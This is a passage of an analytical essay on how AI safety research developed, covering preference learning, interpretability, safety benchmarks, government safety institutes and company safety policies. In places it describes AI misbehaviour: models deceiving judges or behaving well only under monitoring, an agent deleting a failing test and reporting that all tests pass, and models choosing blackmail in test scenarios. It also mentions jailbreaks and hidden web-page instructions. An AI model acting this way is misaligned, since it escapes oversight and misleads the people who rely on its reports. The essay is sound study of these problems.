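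In 2026 academics still study small changes to images, but attacks on language models are more pressing. People look for jailbreaks, wordings that make a model help with something it normally refuses, or they hide instructions in a web page that the model will read. An attacker can write almost anything, so researchers have no agreed set S of permitted changes and no obvious equivalent of the worst-case guarantee. This is close to the situation that Gilmer and colleagues asked the field to study.

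### Learning from human preferences

Another of the 2016 problems, scalable oversight, concerned judgements that people can't practically be asked to make often. The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and it can't ask the staff about every object. This problem reflected an older fear that a powerful machine would pursue whatever goal its designers had written down, even if they had written it badly.

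Learning from human preferences lets researchers train a system without writing down its goal. A good backflip, for example, is hard to define with a formula, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better. In 2017 Paul Christiano, who had co-written the 2016 paper, published an influential version of the method with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, in which people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one they preferred.

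A reward model learns from these choices. It gives every clip, or every answer from a chatbot, a score r, and predicts people's choices by the formula

P(A preferred to B) = eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᴮ⁾)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under the model. The robot or chatbot then trains against the reward model, which can score millions of attempts.

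OpenAI soon needed a method like this for its products. GPT-3, released in 2020, could do many useful things, but getting it to do them took skill because it had learned to continue text rather than follow instructions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that it had trained versions of GPT-3 on human preferences, and that people preferred one version's answers to those of the original model, which was over a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same general method.

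The method was clearly a good investment for a company. It also helped alignment researchers, who could now study how real systems respond to human judgement and learn about failures from millions of users.

But the reward model learns what people approve of, and people can be wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to a medical question, both containing the same error, and the person comparing them isn't a doctor. She prefers the more confident answer, so the reward model learns to score confident answers higher. The formula can't be used to tell that both answers are bad, because it uses only the difference between their scores. If both scores rose by 10, the prediction would still be 73%.

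Hendrycks and colleagues connected this problem with adversarial examples. A program that maximises a learned reward has an incentive to exploit the reward model's mistakes, much as an attacker exploits a classifier's. They added that a capable program might learn to deceive people simply because deception earned approval. Ordinary preference training works best on cases that people can easily judge, and scalable oversight was meant to deal with the rest.

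Companies now routinely use preference learning to train chatbots. Developers have also replaced some human judges with AI models, and in mathematics and programming they often reward answers that pass an automatic check. An engineer can therefore spend years on techniques that came partly from alignment research without thinking about alignment the way the field's founders did.

### Krueger's account, and a reply

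David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, had expected scientists to take an interest in AI safety out of curiosity, since it raises the sort of basic problems they usually love. In his account, they instead became interested when alignment methods proved useful for large language models. Professors used to tell students who wanted to work on alignment that it was a waste of time. A few years later, nearly everyone accepted it as a core technical problem, though they usually added that it didn't threaten humanity's existence.

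Krueger enjoyed the attention but had mixed feelings. Once people approached AI safety as machine learning, he says, it became hard to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able. For example, the same training made OpenAI's 2022 models both more obedient and more useful. Krueger feared a middle stage in which alignment works well enough for people to use AI everywhere but not well enough to make it safe. He had helped write a 2018 research agenda on reward modelling, and says he insisted that it point out how little the method does to show that a system can be trusted.

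An optimist can reply that a safety technique will spread if it makes products better, even among companies that aren't persuaded AI could cause extinction. A company will adopt a technique that makes its product worse only under legal pressure or from conscience, and its competitors may not follow. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped for something similar when they observed that nobody asks for a "safe bridge", because everyone assumes that engineers design bridges to be safe.

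This reply is convincing for failures that customers can see. A chatbot that insults people loses business, so its developer will fix it. The reply is much weaker for a model that behaves well in testing and badly later, or one that has learned to please its judges, because customers may have nothing to complain about until it is too late. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't trust the market to deal with such cases either. They cited Boeing, which took shortcuts on safety to keep up with a competitor and produced the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

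Progress in safety is also hard to judge because safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. Critics use the term "safetywashing" for presenting general capability gains as progress in safety. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has expressed regret about adopting machine learning's terms.

Krueger describes mission drift, but he also says that from 2021 onwards more and more AI researchers, including professors at least as senior as himself, told him they were seriously worried about human extinction. He thinks the models' new capabilities had changed their minds. He is recalling conversations, and he has long wanted his colleagues to worry more, so we can't tell from his account how common the change was. But if he is right, the host discipline took up the useful methods first, and some of its members later came to share the founders' concern for other reasons.

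### Two communities looking inside language models

A model that has learned to get good ratings from its evaluators might behave well only while it is being monitored. Hendrycks and colleagues compared this to Volkswagen, which designed cars to get around emissions monitoring. If testing a model's behaviour isn't enough, researchers need to look inside it. Interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained network produces its answers.

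Chris Olah, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, when he was at OpenAI. He wanted to distinguish his work on image classifiers from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a classifier's answer. His group wanted to find the steps by which a classifier computes its answer from the pixels, and later compared this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

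Their best-known result in language concerns how a model predicts that B comes next in the sequence ABABA. The model uses attention heads, parts of the network that look back over the earlier text. One head finds an earlier A, and another picks out whatever followed it. Researchers can switch these heads off and see whether the prediction gets worse, which is better evidence of their role than observing that they are active at the right moment.

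This approach was new for image classifiers, but Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) argue in *Mechanistic?* that for language it mostly continued existing work. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, had been looking inside neural language models since about 2016. They had a popular workshop from 2018, and their main professional association added a section on the subject to its conference in 2020. Olah and several colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021, and many newcomers followed them without learning much about the older work.

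The older researchers noticed that newcomers were reinventing existing methods, and one of them, Jacob Andreas, joked online that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular fact, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's internal activity. Specialists had found years earlier that many probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network, which meant that the probes were learning the task themselves instead of reading the answer from the network. They had developed controls to prevent this mistake, but newcomers who didn't know the literature risked repeating it.

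The newcomers often came from outside the language field, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they feared that AI might end in catastrophe. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on internet forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed academic publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities. As a result, many older researchers didn't know the new community existed. The founders' mission had thus helped isolate the field from the people best able to correct it.

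Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic" in use. The strictest requires a causal explanation of the steps inside a network, while a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also mean whatever the newer community produces, or interpretability in general. Defining the word by community can give odd results. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading member of the newer community, counted one technique as mechanistic but not the paper he credited for it. Other researchers had applied that technique to neural networks two years before the paper.

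Both authors had published in the older tradition. Much of their evidence of resentment comes from social media, which shows that people complained but not how often the complaints were fair. But they support the charge of reinvention with many earlier papers. They also credit the newcomers with real discoveries, such as how attention heads work in pairs, and with making interpretability popular.

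That popularity also changed the older community. Charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and students were keen to work on it. Many established researchers began to describe their own work as mechanistic, even where their methods had hardly changed. In cognitive science, the largest discipline gradually filled a shared journal, whereas in interpretability an established specialty took on the name of a smaller group with a generous patron, so it isn't clear which group absorbed the other. The two also mixed only partly, since the newcomers started submitting to general machine-learning conferences but still largely avoided the specialist language conferences.

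Interpretability gained experiments that anyone can repeat on a real network, but lost some of its connection to the safety questions that motivated it. A complete explanation of how a model continues the sequence ABABA wouldn't show whether the model would deceive its users. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that even this explanation is incomplete, because the attention heads don't account for how the model recognises a repeating pattern.

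In 2026 interpretability is an established research topic at universities and AI companies, but nobody can use it to certify that a model has no hidden aims. Much recent work has relied on sparse autoencoders, tools meant to break a network's tangled internal activity into separate, recognisable features. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team made them a lower priority, partly because they had done worse at detecting harmful requests than simple probes, which earlier researchers had been using for almost a decade.

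Some people in AI safety doubt that mechanistic interpretability will do much to prevent a catastrophe. Saphra and Wiegreffe expect that if this became the general view, some of the generous funding could disappear and many newcomers might leave, while others would carry on because they want to understand the tools they use. The research would then survive in the host discipline even though its patrons had given up on it as a way to prevent disaster.

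## AI safety as trustworthy AI and as evaluation science

Machine-learning researchers took up the AI safety problems whose results they could score and publish. Regulators and corporate buyers instead need to decide whether a particular system is acceptable. Since about 2019, policymakers have drawn up lists of properties that make an AI system "trustworthy". More recently, a loose group of researchers has tried to turn the testing of AI systems into a science.

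### Four fears and two lists

A group of outside experts wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). They published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version the following April. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and turn this definition into seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

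The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its own list four years later, as part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The system is accurate and reliable, doesn't endanger people, and withstands attacks and unexpected events. It protects privacy and keeps harmful bias under control. Its users can understand its output, and its makers are transparent and accountable. The two lists overlap heavily. The main differences are that the Europeans made human oversight a separate requirement and included effects on society and the environment.

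A bank could use either list to check a program that scores loan applicants. The table shows how well the lists cover four things that people in AI safety worry about.

| Concern | European guidelines (2019) | NIST's list (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Technical robustness and safety, including a fallback plan | "Valid and reliable" and "safe" |
| Misuse | Resilience to attack and abuse | "Secure and resilient", which covers abuse and misuse |
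| Deception by the system | Users must know they are dealing with a machine | Openness about the system and its outputs |
| Loss of control | Human oversight, including a way to stop the system | The ability to shut down or modify a system, under "safe" |

Accidents and misuse fit easily into trustworthy AI. NIST even mentions model theft and adversarial examples, the altered inputs that machine-learning researchers had studied for years.

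Both lists treat transparency as something developers owe to users and regulators. Neither has a requirement that covers a system deceiving its developers, for instance by behaving well only during tests.

Loss of control is harder to judge. Both lists provide for a way to stop a system, which resembles what the founders of AI safety wanted, but a stop button is useful only if people notice the problem in time and the system doesn't prevent them from pressing it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried about machines that would meet neither condition. The European experts mentioned long-term concerns such as superintelligence separately from the seven requirements, and noted that many people found such concerns unrealistic.

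NIST also expects organisations to balance the characteristics according to context, which makes sense for a trade-off between accuracy and privacy. Somebody who fears extinction would object to treating that risk as one consideration among seven, although NIST says that risks of serious injury or death need the most urgent attention. NIST is now revising the framework.

### A code that includes loss of control

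The European Union went much further in July 2025 with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Developers who sign that chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes it lists include deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. A developer has to decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable, test the model, reduce the risk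 where necessary, and report to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The code differs from the earlier lists partly because those had to suit lending software as well as the most capable models. It is still good evidence that a field's mission does not always fade when older institutions take it up. Concerns that Yudkowsky had published outside any university became duties for some of the world's largest companies, and no university department had to adopt them first.

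However, the duties are only as effective as the tests. If nobody can reliably measure a model's tendency to deceive, a developer can test a deceptive model and honestly report that it found no deception.

### The institutes change their names

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to do this kind of testing. The institute's original concerns included chemical and biological weapons and the loss of control over a superintelligent machine, according to *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025). On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute.

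Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The government also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*).

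People disagreed about how much had changed. UKAuthority quotes the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that its focus had been on security from the start. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was disappointed by what it saw as a move away from safety towards national security.

Hogarth's case is stronger on the founders' concerns. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In July 2025 the institute launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. By 2026 the AI Security Institute was part of the Cabinet Office and described its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, without mentioning security. The Ada Lovelace Institute's case is stronger on fairness, which is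 on both trustworthiness lists but which the government explicitly ruled out as a focus. In Harding and Kirk-Giannini's terms, the AI Security Institute moved closer to the "Catastrophic Conception" of AI safety even though it removed "safety" from its name.

The American change was sharper. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk quotes Lutnick's complaint that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The centre would study "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, as well as foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) adds that it would oppose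 burdensome regulation abroad.

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presents the centre as having the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) instead sees a shift from long-term risks and public accountability towards speed and competition. The organisation mostly survived. According to NIST (2025), the centre stayed inside NIST and became industry's main government contact for testing. That autumn it published a prominent evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which covered their security flaws and how often they repeated the Chinese government's views. Such work needs much the same skills as before, but its purpose is closer to competition between countries.

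The word "demonstrable" also excludes any risk that nobody can demonstrate until the model is much more capable. The founders' main example of such a risk was loss of control.

### What a score on 50 tasks can tell us

Suppose testers give a model 50 tasks in which somebody tries to trick it into revealing a password. It keeps the secret in 35 of them, so it scores 70%. There are many other tricks the testers could have tried, and another 50 would probably have given a slightly different score. This is sampling error. If the testers chose their tasks at random, its usual size, called the standard error, is

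√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/50) ≈ 0.065

The 95% range extends about twice that far on either side of the score, from 57% to 83%. Now suppose a second model keeps the secret in 40 of a separate 50 tasks, for a score of 80%. The 95% range for the difference between the models runs from −7 to +27 points, so the testers can't tell which model is safer. They would need about 900 tasks to measure either score to within 3 points.

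A perfect score needs a different calculation, because the formula would give an error of zero. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of 50 successes in a row is (1 − f)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when f is about 5.8%. A model that never reveals the password in 50 tests could still reveal it about once in 17 attempts.

These ranges also depend on the tasks being typical, which they often aren't. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. One of the paper's examples is a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how it handles larger ones. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical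 tests.

Adding more tasks doesn't help if a test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim people want to make with it. If the password tricks are all crude and in English, 900 of them will precisely measure resistance to crude tricks in English. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", a common target in alignment, is one of their examples.

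Their review has weaknesses too. Only 46 papers had two reviewers, whose agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). This matters more for judgements such as whether a definition is contested than for facts such as whether a paper reports a statistical test.

Even the choice of scoring formula can undermine validity. In a test called R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did (agents are systems that take actions, such as sending emails) and labels each record safe or unsafe. Its main score, F₁, combines precision P, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall R, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

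F₁ = 2PR/(P + R)

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, considered a program that labels every record unsafe without reading it. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall (R) is 1, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so its precision (P) is 0.527. Its score is 0.69, higher than that of five of the 21 models they tested.

### Who wants a science of evaluation

Complaints like these have led to several proposals for a more scientific approach. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft Research, Hugging Face, Stanford, Berkeley and MIT wrote *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which draws lessons from how people test aircraft, vehicles and medicines. The paper argues that measures should apply to real-world performance, that researchers should keep refining them, and that the field needs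 its own institutions and norms.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a problem for the social sciences, which have long tried to measure contested concepts such as democracy and intelligence. They argue that researchers should first define exactly what a term such as "fairness" means in a test, so that others can dispute the definition separately from the score. This takes a lot of work, and Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, have since built AI tools to help with it.

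*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) takes its standards from risk management instead. Of the 210 safety benchmarks it reviews, 81% tested only risks that people already understood well. For 79%, the main or only result was a pass-or-fail rate, which ignores how bad each failure is. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of harm.

They also suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make the request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content. In a large collection of real conversations, requests for sexual content were also over a hundred times as common. The expected failures are therefore about one in 90,000 conversations for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (The review gives about one in 830 for sexual content, which doesn't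 follow from its own inputs.) For everyday harms, this is better than using the failure rate alone. It would mislead for requests for help with a biological weapon, which are very rare but where a single failure could be a disaster, unless the tester also multiplied by the severity.

A science of evaluation could therefore develop within at least three fields: safety engineering, social science and machine learning. So far, most of the places to publish are in machine learning. NeurIPS, one of its leading conferences, has a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, and Bean and colleagues found that the number of benchmark papers rose steeply every year. Publishing there rewards researchers more for creating a new test than for checking whether an old one works, much as operations researchers got more credit for a new method than for helping a port.

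*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and concludes that the field covers risks broadly but lacks mature methods. Of the 40, 24 measure only safety, so a model could score well on them by doing nothing useful.

### How Ren and colleagues tested the tests

David Krueger had complained that safety research had become hard to tell apart from work that simply makes AI more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the problem with a three-step method. The project came from the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, had led the 2021 revision of the field's problem list, so the criticism came from inside the field.

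1. They collected the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning.
2. They combined the 12 scores into one capability score per model, giving more weight to tests that separated the models well. (This is the first principal component, which accounted for about 71% of the variation.)
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

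If five models are in the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100%, and reversed rankings give −100%. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it should test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Methods for supervising models on long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
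| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common false beliefs | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a "safety" benchmark with a correlation of 80% measures capability about as much as the ordinary tests do. Ren and colleagues put around half of the benchmarks they studied in this group. A company could raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety.

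They give a neat example of how this happens with calibration, which means knowing how sure to be. One common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two terms in their simplified version. If a model is always c confident and is right with probability q, the score is

(q − c)² + q(1 − q)

and lower is better. Take a model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A second model is 95% confident and right 90% of the time, so it is slightly overconfident, but it scores 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925. The second model wins because it is more accurate. Across the chatbots, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone had only 20.1%.

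Ren and colleagues also suggest that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to please grantmakers, and that companies may do so to look responsible. They thought "scalable oversight", one of the five problems from 2016, had shifted toward capability work, because people increasingly used the term for methods that improve mathematics scores. The patrons' own grants may have encouraged this mission drift.

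### Objections and later work

Readers raised several objections in the discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's own summary of the study. One pointed out that the more capable models were often newer and may have had more safety training, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other. Developers could also reverse the result for weapons knowledge by removing that knowledge from their best models. The team accepted that the correlations depend on which models are included, and called them a starting point for guessing which problems will persist.

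Another reader noted that a correlation doesn't show how much a score moves. If the best and worst models differ by only one point on a safety test, a company can't boast much about the gain, even if the rankings match exactly. As the study itself says, a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good. A test that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero.

The correlations are also imprecise because the sample of models is small. If we treat the 26 chatbots as a random sample, a measured correlation of 40%, Ren and colleagues' limit for "low", has a rough 95% range from about zero to 70%. For a measured correlation of 80%, the range is about 58% to 91%. Their findings about the benchmarks most correlated with capabilities are therefore fairly secure, but benchmarks near the limit could belong on either side of it.

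Wang and colleagues, five independent researchers, ran into this problem. Across seven models, those better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge were worse at resisting harmful tasks in another test, AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64). Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

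The 18 models also ranked very differently across the safety tests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score in AgentHarm, but in R-Judge it correctly recognised only 4% of the harmless records. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the model completes and doesn't count refusals separately, so a model could look safe because it can't follow the instructions. Such a score would get worse as the model became more capable, which is the opposite of safetywashing but just as misleading.

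Some evidence that more capable models behave worse has held up better. In the same study, models with more knowledge were more likely to choose blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, though this result is exploratory and comes from 21 models released in 2024 and 2025. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports similar preliminary findings from several other groups, and notes that agents often recognise an action as unsafe and do it anyway. This supports Ren and colleagues' suspicion that tests of moral knowledge, such as ETHICS, don't measure how a model will behave.

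The safetywashing study has also become a model for checking other claims. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on what AI can do, cites it as the closest precedent for its own method. In this case, an idea from AI safety has spread to research on a different subject and is still credited to its source.

### Lessons from older safety engineering

Engineers were making dangerous machines safer long before chatbots existed. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that engineers can show that an aircraft has an extremely low chance of failure, but that nobody can yet give similar guarantees for machine learning.

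Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University and a long-standing machine-learning researcher, has tried to connect the two traditions. His *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025) starts from the engineers' usual procedure. They define the conditions in which a system will operate, divide them into scenarios, and look for hazards in each. They estimate how likely and severe each harm is, agree on an acceptable risk, design the system to meet it, and check that it does. Machine-learning researchers more often gather as much data as they can, much of it collected for other purposes. Their system may then perform worst in the situations that matter, because the data contain few examples of them.

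His figure for an acceptable risk on a freeway is one death in 100 million hours. By the same reasoning as for the 50 passwords, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours of testing without a death, or over 34,000 years of continuous driving. No benchmark can do that, so engineers also need to understand how the system works and what could go wrong with it.

They also keep monitoring a system after its release. Dietterich borrows the idea that safety is a control problem from Nancy Leveson, an expert on accidents. The people who build, run and regulate a system must keep detecting disturbances, such as budget cuts or unfamiliar conditions, and correcting for them. This is feedback in Wiener's sense, although the talk's references don't include him.

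Near misses are especially useful because they reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt, but they can be hard to recognise. Suppose a self-driving car must stay two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps clear, so the car's records show a gap of more than two metres. To notice the near miss, an engineer has to ask what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still.

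Dietterich thinks general-purpose AI fits this tradition poorly. Nobody can list all the conditions in which people will use a chatbot, the possible harms are extremely varied, and new versions arrive before anyone understands the old ones. The organisations that would have to act as the controller are also underdeveloped. Safety engineers can therefore take over most of the problem for a warehouse robot, but they do not yet have a method for the most capable models, although they can offer good habits.

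### What evaluation can establish and leaves undone

Evaluators can firmly establish that a model is able to write a cyberattack by getting it to write a working one once. They can also estimate how often it will fail under similar conditions by testing it on enough typical tasks, and a single failure can refute a developer's claim that it never fails.

The opposite conclusions are much harder to reach. A model that fails at a dangerous task may succeed with better instructions or tools, and one that behaves well may have recognised the test. A larger sample doesn't help if the model recognises every test. Yu and colleagues found that only two of 210 benchmarks could reveal unanticipated risks.

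Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. NIST leaves that decision to human judgement, and under the European code the developer proposes its own thresholds. Better statistics can inform the decision, but the people who bear the risk may still reasonably want a say in it.

Measuring a danger also does not reduce it. In the imaginary case of fire-spread studies, a university could map every town's fire risk to the nearest percentage point while nobody cleared any brush. Evaluation science could likewise gain its own journals and professorships without anyone learning how to build a model that doesn't deceive people. It would still be useful to people trying to build one, because they need to know whether they have succeeded. Most of them would need access to the largest models, which belong to a few companies. Those companies also decide whether a bad result delays a release.

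## AI safety work inside AI companies

An AI company makes the systems that people in AI safety worry about, whereas political science departments did not cause the wars that area specialists studied. The company's safety researchers can therefore change those systems directly, and its managers have a commercial interest in what the researchers find.

### What a company offers

According to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than a computer science department can afford. A company can let its staff study such a model before outsiders see it. It also pays much better. The average doctoral student in computer science gets roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Some company researchers, however, say they have little more access than academics do.

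These advantages attract people from the field's own organisations. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of the non-profit Apollo Research, and Jasmine Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, before both joined OpenAI. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Tomek Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety bodies, describes what they did there. Wang co-led the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and Korbak helped write the company's safety strategy. These roles gave them more influence over a product than most professors have.

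### What a company controls

Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure, but suspected this would be harder now. From about 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind put tighter limits on what their staff could publish.

The most detailed account of OpenAI's review process comes from a former employee who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. He remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most of their comments were about appearances, he said, and people avoided projects they didn't expect to be cleared for publication. Anonymous testimony from one company can't show how common this is. But if he is right, company researchers behave much like demographers who choose dissertation topics that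 sociologists will like, so reviewers rarely need to reject a paper.

A company can also dismiss its researchers, who have no tenure. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni around early October 2026, after a dispute that began with the notes its models write.

Since late 2024, many models have worked through problems in writing before they answer. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, helps people supervise the model. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might delete a test that the program keeps failing, then report only that every test now passes. A monitor that reads the chain of thought may find the deletion mentioned there and raise an alarm.

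Some new designs might let models reason for longer while writing less down. Balesni helped draft a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide this written reasoning from people. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said they had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company's public statement was no more specific, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

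Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. He is not a neutral source, but the dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI had good reasons for them.

The case also shows that a safety problem can be a trade secret. A researcher who wants several companies to avoid a dangerous design has to discuss designs with people outside his company. Anthropic has promised "employee-like access" to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, but it too tells its staff not to share details of model architectures.

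### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Publishing safety papers costs a company little compared with delaying a model, so expensive decisions are a better test of whether the mission survives. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections that each level required. The policy committed Anthropic to an expensive decision, pausing development and deployment, if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was slightly more cautious: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training".

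Anthropic dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Version 3.4 took effect in July and kept the same main sections.

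Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who gave a more competitive reason, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". To see how this could be true, suppose Anthropic's next model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe and a rival's carries 3%. If Anthropic pauses, its 1% disappears. But if its customers and engineers then move to the rival, which speeds up, the rival's risk might rise to 5%, and the pause would have done harm. In this example, a pause helps only if it adds less than one percentage point to the rival's risk.

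Nobody can measure these numbers, and the rival can make the same argument about Anthropic. If every company accepts the argument, none will pause, however dangerous their models become. It is a much better case for regulation that binds all the companies than for trusting any one of them.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the field's main patron, Open Philanthropy, and later joined Anthropic, argued for the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI blogger thezvi reports Karnofsky's view that specific commitments had been a mistake and that aspirational goals would work better. thezvi himself asks whether people can still trust the company after it abandoned its commitments. Karnofsky's support suggests that managers did not simply overrule everyone who cared about safety when Anthropic dropped the pledge. People who share the founding mission can disagree about whether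 a pause would serve it, though it would be easier to believe that Anthropic had judged this impartially if the new policy were more burdensome to it than the old one.

The pledge had some lasting influence. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted similar policies, and says that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them. A company can't rewrite the resulting laws on its own, as it can its policy.

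### The safety teams that OpenAI broke up

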